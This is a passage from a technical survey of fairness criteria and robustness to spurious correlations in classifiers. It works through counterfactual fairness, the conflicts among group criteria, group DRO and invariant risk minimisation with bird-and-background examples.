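for all x, y, a and a′, where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received with attribute a′. This is counterfactual invariance applied to a protected attribute, with room for randomness in the prediction. The calculation has three steps. An analyst infers the person's unobserved background factors from the data, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything that the attribute affects.

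In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses car colour and leaves out race would overcharge people of that race. Suppose that the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and that accident risk equals U. Risk is then exactly X − A. A regression on both colour and race finds this formula, so its predictions depend only on aggressiveness. A regression on colour alone can't separate race from aggressiveness, so leaving race out of the input creates the bias.

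Anthis and Veitch point out that the counterfactual may be ambiguous. It is unclear whether a black defendant, had he been white, would also have had white parents, and whether they would have raised him in the same neighbourhood. Different answers give different counterfactual records, so the same classifier could count as fair under one answer and biased under another. But they argue that the counterfactual approach matches how US courts reason. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a disproportionate impact across racial groups was not enough to prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part.

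### Two reasons to exclude an attribute

In the insurance example, race does not affect accidents, just as the background does not affect a bird's species. A predictor should therefore do just as well without using the attribute when the misleading association is absent. Anthis and Veitch prove a version of this for associations created by selection. Among counterfactually fair predictors, the one with the lowest loss on the selected data is the best possible predictor in the population without selection. If selection depended on the label, the result also requires each label to be equally common in the selected data and in that population.

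In lending, a creditor may be forbidden to use an attribute even if it predicts default. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits US creditors from discriminating by race, sex, marital status or age, among other attributes. Kusner and colleagues imagine that prejudiced employers reject job applicants of one race and that unemployment makes people more likely to default. Race then affects default through unemployment, so even a perfect predictor of default is not counterfactually fair.

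The same predictor satisfies equalized odds, which allows predictions to depend on the attribute through the label. Equalized odds is therefore better suited to attributes that are irrelevant to the task than to attributes with real effects that the decision should ignore, as in the earlier example of pregnancy and absence from work. A protected attribute should also sometimes influence the decision. *Classification* notes that the right medication sometimes depends on race because race correlates with underlying causes, so forcing medication to be independent of race could harm patients.

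The recorded label can also be wrong in a way that depends on the attribute. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there have more arrests even if they commit no more crimes. A classifier with equal error rates across groups, measured against arrest records, would reproduce the difference in policing.

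### Why the criteria conflict

Most of the conflicts arise when the groups differ in base rate, the share of people whose true label is 1. Let the base rates be p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, with p ≠ q.

**Demographic parity and equalized odds.** If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the share of positive predictions in the first group is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

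Replacing p with q gives the share in the other group, and the difference between the two shares is (p − q)(TPR − FPR). Demographic parity therefore requires TPR = FPR, which means that the prediction is statistically independent of the label.

This proof applies only to labels with two values. Suppose a disease can be mild, moderate or severe, and a test flags none of the mild cases, half of the moderate ones and all of the severe ones. In one group of patients, 40% of cases are mild, 20% moderate and 40% severe. In another, 20% are mild, 60% moderate and 20% severe. The test flags half of each group, and at each level of severity it flags both groups at the same rate, so it satisfies both criteria and is still informative about severity.

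**Demographic parity and sufficiency.** No score, however accurate, can satisfy both criteria when the groups' base rates, p and q, differ. Under sufficiency, the share of positive labels at each score is the same in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of these shares over its members' scores. Demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, so the base rates would be equal, which contradicts p ≠ q.

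**Calibration and equal scores given the label.** Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a weaker condition than equalized odds for scores. They require only that people with the same label have the same average score in both groups. Let m₁ be the average for people with a positive label and m₀ the average for the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

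p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀ = p, or (1 − p) m₀ = p(1 − m₁).

The same equation holds with q in place of p. If m₁ were below 1, then m₀/(1 − m₁) would have to equal both p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q), which are different. So m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, and the score is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

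**Predictive parity and equal error rates.** Chouldechova's result applies to predicted classes. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up a share p(1 − FNR) of all people, where FNR is the false negative rate, and false positives make up (1 − p)FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct, fixes the ratio between them. Rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

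In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is about 1.04 and 0.64. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Their false negative rate was in fact lower, which, by the same formula, widens the gap. ProPublica's finding therefore resulted largely from the equal PPVs that Northpointe cited in its defence, combined with the different base rates. This explanation doesn't show that the disparity is acceptable.

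The formula has an exception when a classifier makes no false positives. Its PPV is then 1 in both groups, so it can miss half of the positives in each and still satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds. It fails sufficiency, because its negative predictions are wrong more often in the group with the higher base rate.

A perfect classifier satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency, which otherwise conflict when base rates differ between groups. Its score equals the label, so once either is known, the other can't vary with the attribute. It still violates demographic parity when base rates differ, because its share of positive predictions in each group equals that group's base rate.

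### What calibration misses

The background classifier gives a score of 0.9 to all 500 water images, 450 (90%) of which show waterbirds. It gives a score of 0.1 to all 500 land images, 50 (10%) of which show waterbirds. It is therefore exactly calibrated within each group, although it uses only the background.

The table applies three criteria to the predicted probabilities and adds a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image.

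| Classifier | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Mixed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Background | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Constant 0.5 | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The classifier that relies entirely on the background satisfies calibration by group, but the constant classifier, which ignores its input, does not. Calibration by group only requires each score to match the outcome rate among the examples in each group that receive it. It doesn't require the scores to separate waterbirds from landbirds within a group. For the same reason, a lender who scored every applicant with the average repayment rate of their racial group would satisfy it.

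Calibration by group can even require a classifier to rely on the group attribute. In the earlier example, a classifier that uses only shape should output 0.5 for the birds hidden by fog. But if 90% of such birds on water and 10% of those on land are waterbirds, calibration within each background requires outputs of 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land.

Ordinary training tends to produce classifiers that are calibrated by group. The best possible score, P(Y = 1 | X = x), is calibrated in every group that can be identified from the input. *Classification* reports that a standard model, trained without any fairness constraint to predict income from US census data, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration by group is therefore weak evidence that anyone has dealt with bias.

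Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria is enough to certify fairness in their sense. They write many criteria as a comparison of averages, E[c(X) | A = a] = E[c(X) | A = a′], where c is some function of the input. In a suitable space of functions, the difference between the two groups' data is a vector, and each criterion checks it in one direction. A finite list leaves other directions unchecked, so if the groups' data differ at all, some criterion outside the list fails, even when the base rates are equal.

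The theorem is broad partly because any such function c can serve as a criterion. Images of water and land will always differ in the amount of blue, but that difference isn't a flaw in a classifier that ignores blue. The result matters more when c is a function of the classifier's own score. For example, equal rates of positive predictions at ten thresholds don't guarantee equal rates at an eleventh.

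### Which group criterion does counterfactual fairness imply?

Anthis and Veitch match counterfactual fairness to a group criterion in each of three settings, which differ in how the label and attribute became associated. For these matches, they assume that the association is purely spurious and that no causal effects cancel exactly.

| Source of the association | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
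| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes the police record, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Disease and social status both affect who gets laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Financial records and a protected attribute both affect who joins a bank | Calibration |

The first two matches follow from the path rules already applied to counterfactual invariance. With measurement error, the attribute and X_A^⊥ (the part of the input that the attribute doesn't affect) meet only at the recorded label, so the path between them is blocked. With selection on the label, conditioning on the label blocks the path, as in the earlier case of selected reviews.

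With selection on the predictors, X_A^⊥ affects both the label and a person's chance of entering the data. The label is then independent of the attribute given X_A^⊥. Conditioning on the score instead gives the same independence only if the score retains all the information about the label in X_A^⊥. A constant score is always counterfactually fair but fails calibration by group when base rates differ, so the two criteria are not equivalent for every classifier.

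Anthis and Veitch checked the results on the Adult census data with a simulated protected attribute. The counterfactually fair predictor's gaps were at most 0.004 on the three matching criteria and ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82 on the others. Since the researchers created the associations in the data to fit the causal graphs, the experiment supports the derivations but doesn't show which graph fits a real court or bank. It also tests only whether counterfactual fairness leads to the group criterion, not the reverse.

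Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when nothing confounds the attribute. In that case, the predictions one group would have received with its attribute changed have the same distribution as the other group's actual predictions. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute leave predictions the same, so the two groups' actual predictions have the same distribution. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of university admissions by sex and department, so under that model, evidence against demographic parity is also evidence against counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are essentially equivalent, which is wrong because demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

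*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a counterexample to the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed in each group, and a predictor scores people by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But a person who scores 2 might have had a different score in the other group. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, their expected score there is only 1. This correlation can't be estimated from data, because nobody is observed in both groups. Demographic parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness here only if the analyst assumes that everyone would have the same score in either group.

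### When base rates change

A hospital may check a classifier for fairness in one year and use it in another, after a disease has become more common in one group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this situation in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assuming that P(Y | A) changes while P(X | Y, A) stays the same. A group may then have more or fewer sick patients, but those patients look the same as before.

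A classifier that satisfies equalized odds still satisfies it after this change in base rates. Its true and false positive rates depend only on the classifier and on the inputs of people with a given label in a given group, and neither has changed. The share of positive predictions does change, because it is an average of the two rates, weighted by the base rate.

The test in the earlier hospital example flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If 20% of each of two groups is sick, it flags 24% of each group, so demographic parity holds. If the disease rate in one group rises to 40%, the test flags 38% of that group and still 24% of the other, so demographic parity fails. Predictive parity fails too, because 84% of the flagged patients in the group with the higher disease rate are sick, compared with 67% in the other.

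Demographic parity can survive if the changes happen to balance. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, for a classifier with some predictive value in each of two groups, the changes in base rate must satisfy

Δp₀(TPR₀ − FPR₀) = Δp₁(TPR₁ − FPR₁),

where Δp₀ and Δp₁ are the changes in the two groups. In the example, the disease rates would have to rise by the same number of percentage points. If TPR − FPR were half as large in one group, that group's rate would have to rise by twice as many points.

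The bird data change in this way if waterbirds fall from 90% to 50% of the water images and rise from 10% to 50% of the land images. The gap in average probability between water and land then falls to 0 for the bird classifier and 0.35 for the mixed classifier, but stays at 0.8 for the background classifier. These values equal the gaps given the label, and those gaps given the label did not change. On an evenly mixed test set, demographic parity therefore distinguishes the three classifiers as well as equalized odds does. The background classifier is also no longer calibrated, because only 50% of the images it assigns a probability of 0.9 now show waterbirds.

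The guarantee for equalized odds depends on P(X | Y, A) staying fixed. If a new scanner changes how sick patients' scans look, or one group develops a milder form of the disease, the error rates could change and equalized odds might no longer hold.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider changes in each group's share of the population instead. If a classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, where π is the second group's share. As π goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop equal to the demographic parity gap. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly when the overall rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups.

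The other criteria correspond to stability under different changes. Equal opportunity holds when changing the mix of groups among people with a positive label leaves the overall true positive rate the same. Individual fairness limits how much a prediction can change when a person's features change slightly.

This result is compatible with that of Asiaee and Aryan because Taturyan and colleagues hold the base rate within each group fixed when they vary the mix of groups for demographic parity. The overall rate of positive predictions stays stable, which isn't always desirable. If a bird archive acquires more pictures of water, most of them showing waterbirds, an accurate classifier should predict "waterbird" more often.

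## How do robustness researchers define reliance on a spurious attribute?

Robustness researchers study how a classifier's errors change when the association between label and attribute changes, as it might at another hospital or in another year. In this sense, a bird classifier relies on the background if it makes more mistakes once waterbirds stop appearing mostly on water. Fairness criteria, by contrast, compare groups within one population.

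### Accuracy in the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues use worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The background classifier is right on all 900 images in the majority groups and wrong on all 100 in the minority groups, so its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

The table also includes two other test sets. In the balanced set, the four groups are the same size, so background and label are independent. In the reversed set, 90% of the waterbirds are on land and 90% of the landbirds are on water. The constant classifier always predicts "landbird" under the usual threshold.

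| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the balanced set | Accuracy on the reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 90% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Constant 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. This bound holds however often each type of bird appears with each background, as long as the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

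Sagawa and colleagues also train for the worst case. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the classifier with the smallest value of

max_g E[loss(f(X), Y) | group g].

The background classifier has an average loss of 0.11 in the majority groups and 2.30 in the minority groups. Ordinary training selects it over the constant classifier because its overall average loss is lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.69. The worst-group objective reverses this order because the background classifier's worst-group loss of 2.30 is higher than the constant classifier's 0.69.

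The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. For each training example, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then adjusts the network as usual, but scales the adjustment by the group's weight. To illustrate, if the four weights start at 0.25, the network behaves like the background classifier, and η is 1, one update per group multiplies the minority weights by 10 and the majority weights by 1.11. After rescaling, each minority group has a weight of 0.45 and each majority group 0.05, so the next adjustments mostly reduce errors on the minority groups. Training requires a group label for every example, but using the finished classifier doesn't.

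Group DRO initially helped little, because large networks can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so the group weights have almost no effect. Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent.

| Training setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
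|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Average accuracy stayed above 91% in all twelve cases, so it barely reflected these differences. Ordinary training did worse under the restrictions because a network that can't fit all the data can fit a rare group poorly without raising its average loss much.

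Worst-group accuracy may be low for reasons other than reliance on the background. The group DRO network trained on Waterbirds with the strong penalty was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point less accurate in the largest. With only 56 training images, the smallest group would probably be hard to learn even if the background were irrelevant. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

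### Worst-group accuracy and independence

A classifier's predictions can depend on the attribute even when its worst-group accuracy is high. The mixed classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 100%, yet it gives waterbirds a probability of 0.95 on water and 0.60 on land.

High worst-group accuracy limits how much the predicted classes can depend on the attribute given the label. If the worst-group accuracy is 95%, every group's accuracy is between 95% and 100%, so the error rates for waterbirds on water and on land differ by at most 5 percentage points. At 100%, the predicted classes are independent of the attribute given the label.

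Conversely, the constant classifier's output is independent of the background, both marginally and given the label, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The background classifier has the same worst-group accuracy and the same accuracy on the balanced set, so these two metrics can't distinguish a classifier that uses only the background from one that ignores the image. Comparing accuracy across all four groups reveals the difference, because the background classifier fails on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, whereas the constant classifier fails on waterbirds on both backgrounds.

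### Invariance across environments

Group DRO requires someone to name the attribute and record it for every training example. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose a definition that requires only the environment each example came from. The idea is that an association that differs between the known environments may well differ again in a new one.

Suppose there are two photo archives, each with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 90% of the images in one archive and 80% in the other. Divide the classifier into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a final step w, which turns those features into a prediction. The representation *elicits an invariant predictor* if a single w is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses and two classes, this means that

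P(Y = 1 | Φ(X) = h)

is the same in all environments where the feature value h occurs.

If Φ keeps only the background, the probability of a waterbird given water is 0.9 in one archive and 0.8 in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ keeps only the kind of bird, the probability is 0 or 1 in both. A representation that keeps nothing is invariant too, because the probability is always 0.5. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss:

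minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄ in every environment e.

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w.

The condition resembles sufficiency from the fairness literature, with environments as the groups. The background classifier is calibrated across backgrounds but not across the archives.

If the bird is always clearly visible, ordinary training can also reach zero loss without using the background. IRM is more useful when the relevant feature is unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) analyses a model with two yes-or-no features that fits this case. Suppose the photographs are blurred, so that the visible shape matches the true label only 75% of the time in both archives. The table gives the probabilities of "waterbird".

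| Apparent shape | Background | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Waterbird | Land | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Landbird | Water | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Landbird | Land | 0.06 | 0.25 |

When shape and background disagree, the ordinary classifier predicts the label from the background. Its accuracy on the training images is 85%, compared with 75% for IRM. In a new archive where the background matches the label only 10% of the time, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, while IRM's stays at 75%.

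### The practical penalty

The exact objective is hard to optimise, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best w in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ output the final score, replace w with a single multiplier fixed at 1, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient measures whether scaling all scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, changing the scale would not reduce the loss in any of them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

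For example, suppose waterbirds are coded as 1 and landbirds as −1, and a classifier outputs s on water and −s on land. If the background matches the label with probability m and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is s[s − (2m − 1)]. It is zero at s = 0 in both archives, and otherwise only at s = 0.8 in the 90% archive and s = 0.6 in the 80% archive. The classifier therefore avoids the penalty in both only if s = 0, which means ignoring the background. The blurred shape matches the label with probability 0.75 in both archives, so a classifier that uses the shape instead avoids the penalty in both at s = 0.5.

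Arjovsky and colleagues tested the IRM penalty on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels, then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey digits.

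### Why invariance can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM may need many environments. In their model, the label determines the average value of each feature. This relationship is the same in every environment for invariant features but varies between environments for environmental features. If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. When there are as many or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss generally uses environmental features.

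This is because changes in several features can cancel out. Suppose the amount of water and the brightness of the sky both indicate waterbirds, with strengths of 2 and 1 in one archive and 1 and 2 in the other. Each association varies, but the sum of the two features has a strength of 3 in both archives. If the noise is also the same, a classifier can use the sum and still count as invariant. In a third archive where both associations are reversed, the sum indicates the wrong bird. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only such environmental features can have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

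Their result for non-linear functions is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on nearly all the training data and like an ordinary one on data far from it. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so it would be hard to distinguish from the real solution during training. If the environmental associations are reversed in a sufficiently different environment, it is wrong on almost every example. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it.

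Kamath and colleagues found a problem with the practical penalty. In their example, the shape matches the label 90% of the time, and the background matches it 80% of the time in one archive and 75% in the other. The table compares ordinary training, exact IRM, and the lowest-loss solution with a practical penalty of zero. The last two columns give half the squared error.

| Method | P(waterbird), waterbird shape on water | P(waterbird), waterbird shape on land | Training loss | Loss if the background matches 10% of the time |
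|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero practical penalty | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.38 |

The solution with zero penalty depends more on the background than the ordinary classifier does. In both archives, its scores are too extreme when shape and background agree and not extreme enough when they disagree. A single multiplier can't correct both errors, and their effects on the gradient cancel. All three classifiers still predict according to shape and are right 90% of the time, so in this example the failure affects only the probabilities. Kamath and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

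IRM also has difficulty when label proportions change. If waterbirds fall from 50% to 20% of an archive, the probability that a blurred bird with a waterbird's shape is a waterbird falls from 0.75 to 0.43. The shape is then no longer an invariant predictor in IRM's sense, although it is still independent of the archive given the label.

Experiments gave further reasons for doubt. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later compared methods for handling new environments on seven existing datasets. Lynch and colleagues report that ordinary training with careful tuning did about as well on average as the specialised methods. However, most of those datasets test other changes, such as the shift from photographs to cartoons, so the results provide little evidence about spurious correlations.

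Across the six versions of *Spawrious*, the dog benchmark, a small pretrained network averaged 63.1% test accuracy with ordinary training, 63.5% with group DRO and 60.6% with IRM. The test pairs breeds with backgrounds they never had in training, so group DRO's guarantee for mixtures of the training groups doesn't apply. In three of the versions, two breeds share two backgrounds and swap them between the training environments. Each background therefore indicates the same pair of breeds in both environments, so this association appears invariant during training, but the test reverses it.

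The example from Kamath and colleagues shows that diverse environments alone can't justify IRM's practical penalty. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, still argues that IRM recovers causal features if the environments are diverse enough, and recommends the penalty for chest X-rays from several hospitals.

### Evidence from text classifiers

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained classifiers to predict whether book reviews were helpful, what news articles were about, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways: by making the label determine an inserted word, by giving the word and the label a common cause, or by selecting examples. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments,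 and its direction was reversed in the test data. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with ordinary training before the arrow and IRM after it.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

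IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked. When the two environments were identical, they provided no information about which association was unstable. IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the environments became more different.

The researchers also used real biographies, in which gender is associated with profession. They sampled the biographies so that 99% of the people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession, and reversed the association in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gains were larger for professions with similar biographies, presumably because gender is more useful when the other clues are weak. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

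The strength of the penalty also matters. One experiment added actors' names to film reviews, so that one name usually appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. With ordinary training, the classifier was correct on 87.0% of reviews with the expected name and 57.4% of those with the misleading one. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

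These results are compatible with the earlier failures. Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments to differ in one known shortcut and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. This setup favours IRM, because it leaves few ways to combine unstable features into one that looks stable. They cite an earlier study of sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when researchers built them to differ in a known bias. The new experiments are therefore good evidence that IRM can work with well-chosen environments, but weak evidence about fully trained networks with whatever environments are available.

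### How different must the environments be?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make the role of the environments part of the definition. In a *spurious-correlation instance*, the input is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part, X = X_inv + X_sp. These lie in perpendicular subspaces, meaning that each consists of different combinations of the input's features. Two conditions must hold:

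- P_e(Y | X_inv) is the same in every environment e.
- P_e(X_sp | X_inv) differs between at least two environments.

Removing the spurious correlation means finding the invariant subspace from the data.

If the background matched the bird 90% of the time everywhere, it wouldn't meet the second condition. That condition also doesn't involve the label, so the brightness of the photographs could count as spurious just because the archives use different cameras.

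Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of the environments with a number γ, which describes how much the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones, differs between environments. Much of their analysis uses a linear model in which the spurious features in environment e equal μ_e Y plus random noise, where μ_e contains the strength of each feature's association with the label Y. If these strengths are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant subspace. For instance, if two archives both have a 90% match, shape and background each have a stable association with the label, and it is impossible to determine from the data which of them is the bird.

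A large γ isn't always enough, because one spurious feature may vary a lot while another barely varies. The paper's general condition for identifying the subspace requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, as does the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer environments may be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

If every spurious direction varies sufficiently, and under further regularity conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is about

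n\* = C k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, |E| the number of environments, and C a constant that depends on the noise and other properties of the data. With fewer than half of n\* examples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice n\*, some method has an error that shrinks as the data grow. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments only halves the requirement per environment, so the total stays the same. A few very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

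### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

Even with enough data, an algorithm may be unable to find the invariant subspace in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues prove this under an assumption about a different problem, in which the label depends on the input only through a hidden combination of a few features. They assume that exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate number of examples, but that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size).

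The reduction turns this into a spurious-correlation problem by generating such data separately for each environment and adding one spurious feature, W = μ_e Y + noise, with a different μ_e in each. The hidden combination is then the invariant subspace. Any fast algorithm that approximately found this subspace would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. The argument needs only two environments.

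The assumption is plausible but unproven. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a hidden set of fully connected points in a random network, but they don't claim that it follows from the believed difficulty of that problem. The theorem also doesn't show that the spurious feature causes the difficulty, which lies in finding the hidden combination and would be just as great without W. W is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. An algorithm could discard W to remove the spurious correlation, but might then find nothing else to predict from.

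In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. But it only had to consider 4,845 possible sets of 4 features. With 200 features there would be about 65 million, and the number grows much faster if more of the features are invariant. Fast methods can succeed when the problem has helpful structure, such as when each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between archives. In the blurred-bird example, the background's correlation with the label is 0.8 in one archive and 0.6 in the other, while the shape's is 0.5 in both, so comparing correlations is enough to tell them apart.

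The experiments on images are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST with no difference between the environments, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, compared with 54% for ordinary training. Since IRM had no variation to learn from, some of its advantage must have another cause. In the "high diversity" setting on Waterbirds, the researchers had removed the shared association between bird and background. Ordinary training improved there from 68% to 84%, so much of the gain may reflect a less biased training set.

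### Comparing two features

The definitions so far require groups or environments. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead compare how a model responds to two features. For the birds, consider two kinds of image pairs. In background pairs, the backgrounds differ and the birds are of the same kind. In bird pairs, the birds differ and the backgrounds match. For each kind of pair, let

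S = (share of pairs that the model puts in the same class) − (share that truly belong to the same class).

The background is a *shortcut feature* relative to the bird if S_background < S_bird, and the *shortcut bias* is (S_bird − S_background)/2.

The bird classifier treats every pair correctly, so both values are 0 and there is no shortcut bias. The background classifier assigns different classes to the images in every background pair, which should share a class, and the same class to those in every bird pair, which should not. Its values are −1 and 1, which gives the maximum bias of 1. The mixed classifier has a bias of 0, because the definition uses only predicted classes.

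The constant classifier puts both members of every pair in the same class. This is right for the background pairs and wrong for the bird pairs, so the two values of S are 0 and 1 and the bias is 0.5. The background therefore counts as a shortcut for a classifier that ignores it. A classifier that is right on the majority groups but follows the background on a random half of each minority group also has a bias of 0.5. The measure combines sensitivity to the background with insensitivity to the bird, so it is better to report the two values separately.

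The paper defines a *core feature* as one that always agrees with the true label, and proves that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. When the core feature differs within a pair, the true labels also differ, so S can't be negative. When the core feature is the same, the true labels match, so S can't be positive. The inequality required for a shortcut therefore can't hold.

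Another theorem states that if a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. This is little cause for concern, because the definition allows almost any two-valued function of the input as a feature, including the model's own predicted class. If a model's errors are scattered at random over both kinds of bird, for example, its predicted class differs within some pairs of the same kind and matches within some pairs of different kinds, so the predicted class has a shortcut bias of 1. The definition is informative only when the feature being compared is meaningful, such as the background.

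## How is dependence measured and penalised in training?

An engineer who wants a classifier to satisfy one of these independence conditions can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

minimise E[loss(f(X), Y)] + λ D(f(X), A | Y).

Here D measures how strongly the output depends on the attribute among examples with the same label, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty on that dependence. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. A marginal penalty, D(f(X), A), does not condition on the label.

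The penalty requires the attribute to be recorded for the training examples, but the finished classifier needs only the input. In the Alzheimer's example from Kavak and colleagues, the engineers must know each patient's age during training, but a doctor can later submit a scan without giving the patient's age.

Networks learn from batches, small random samples of perhaps 64 examples. A useful D therefore needs an estimate that works on one batch and changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so that training can reduce it step by step.

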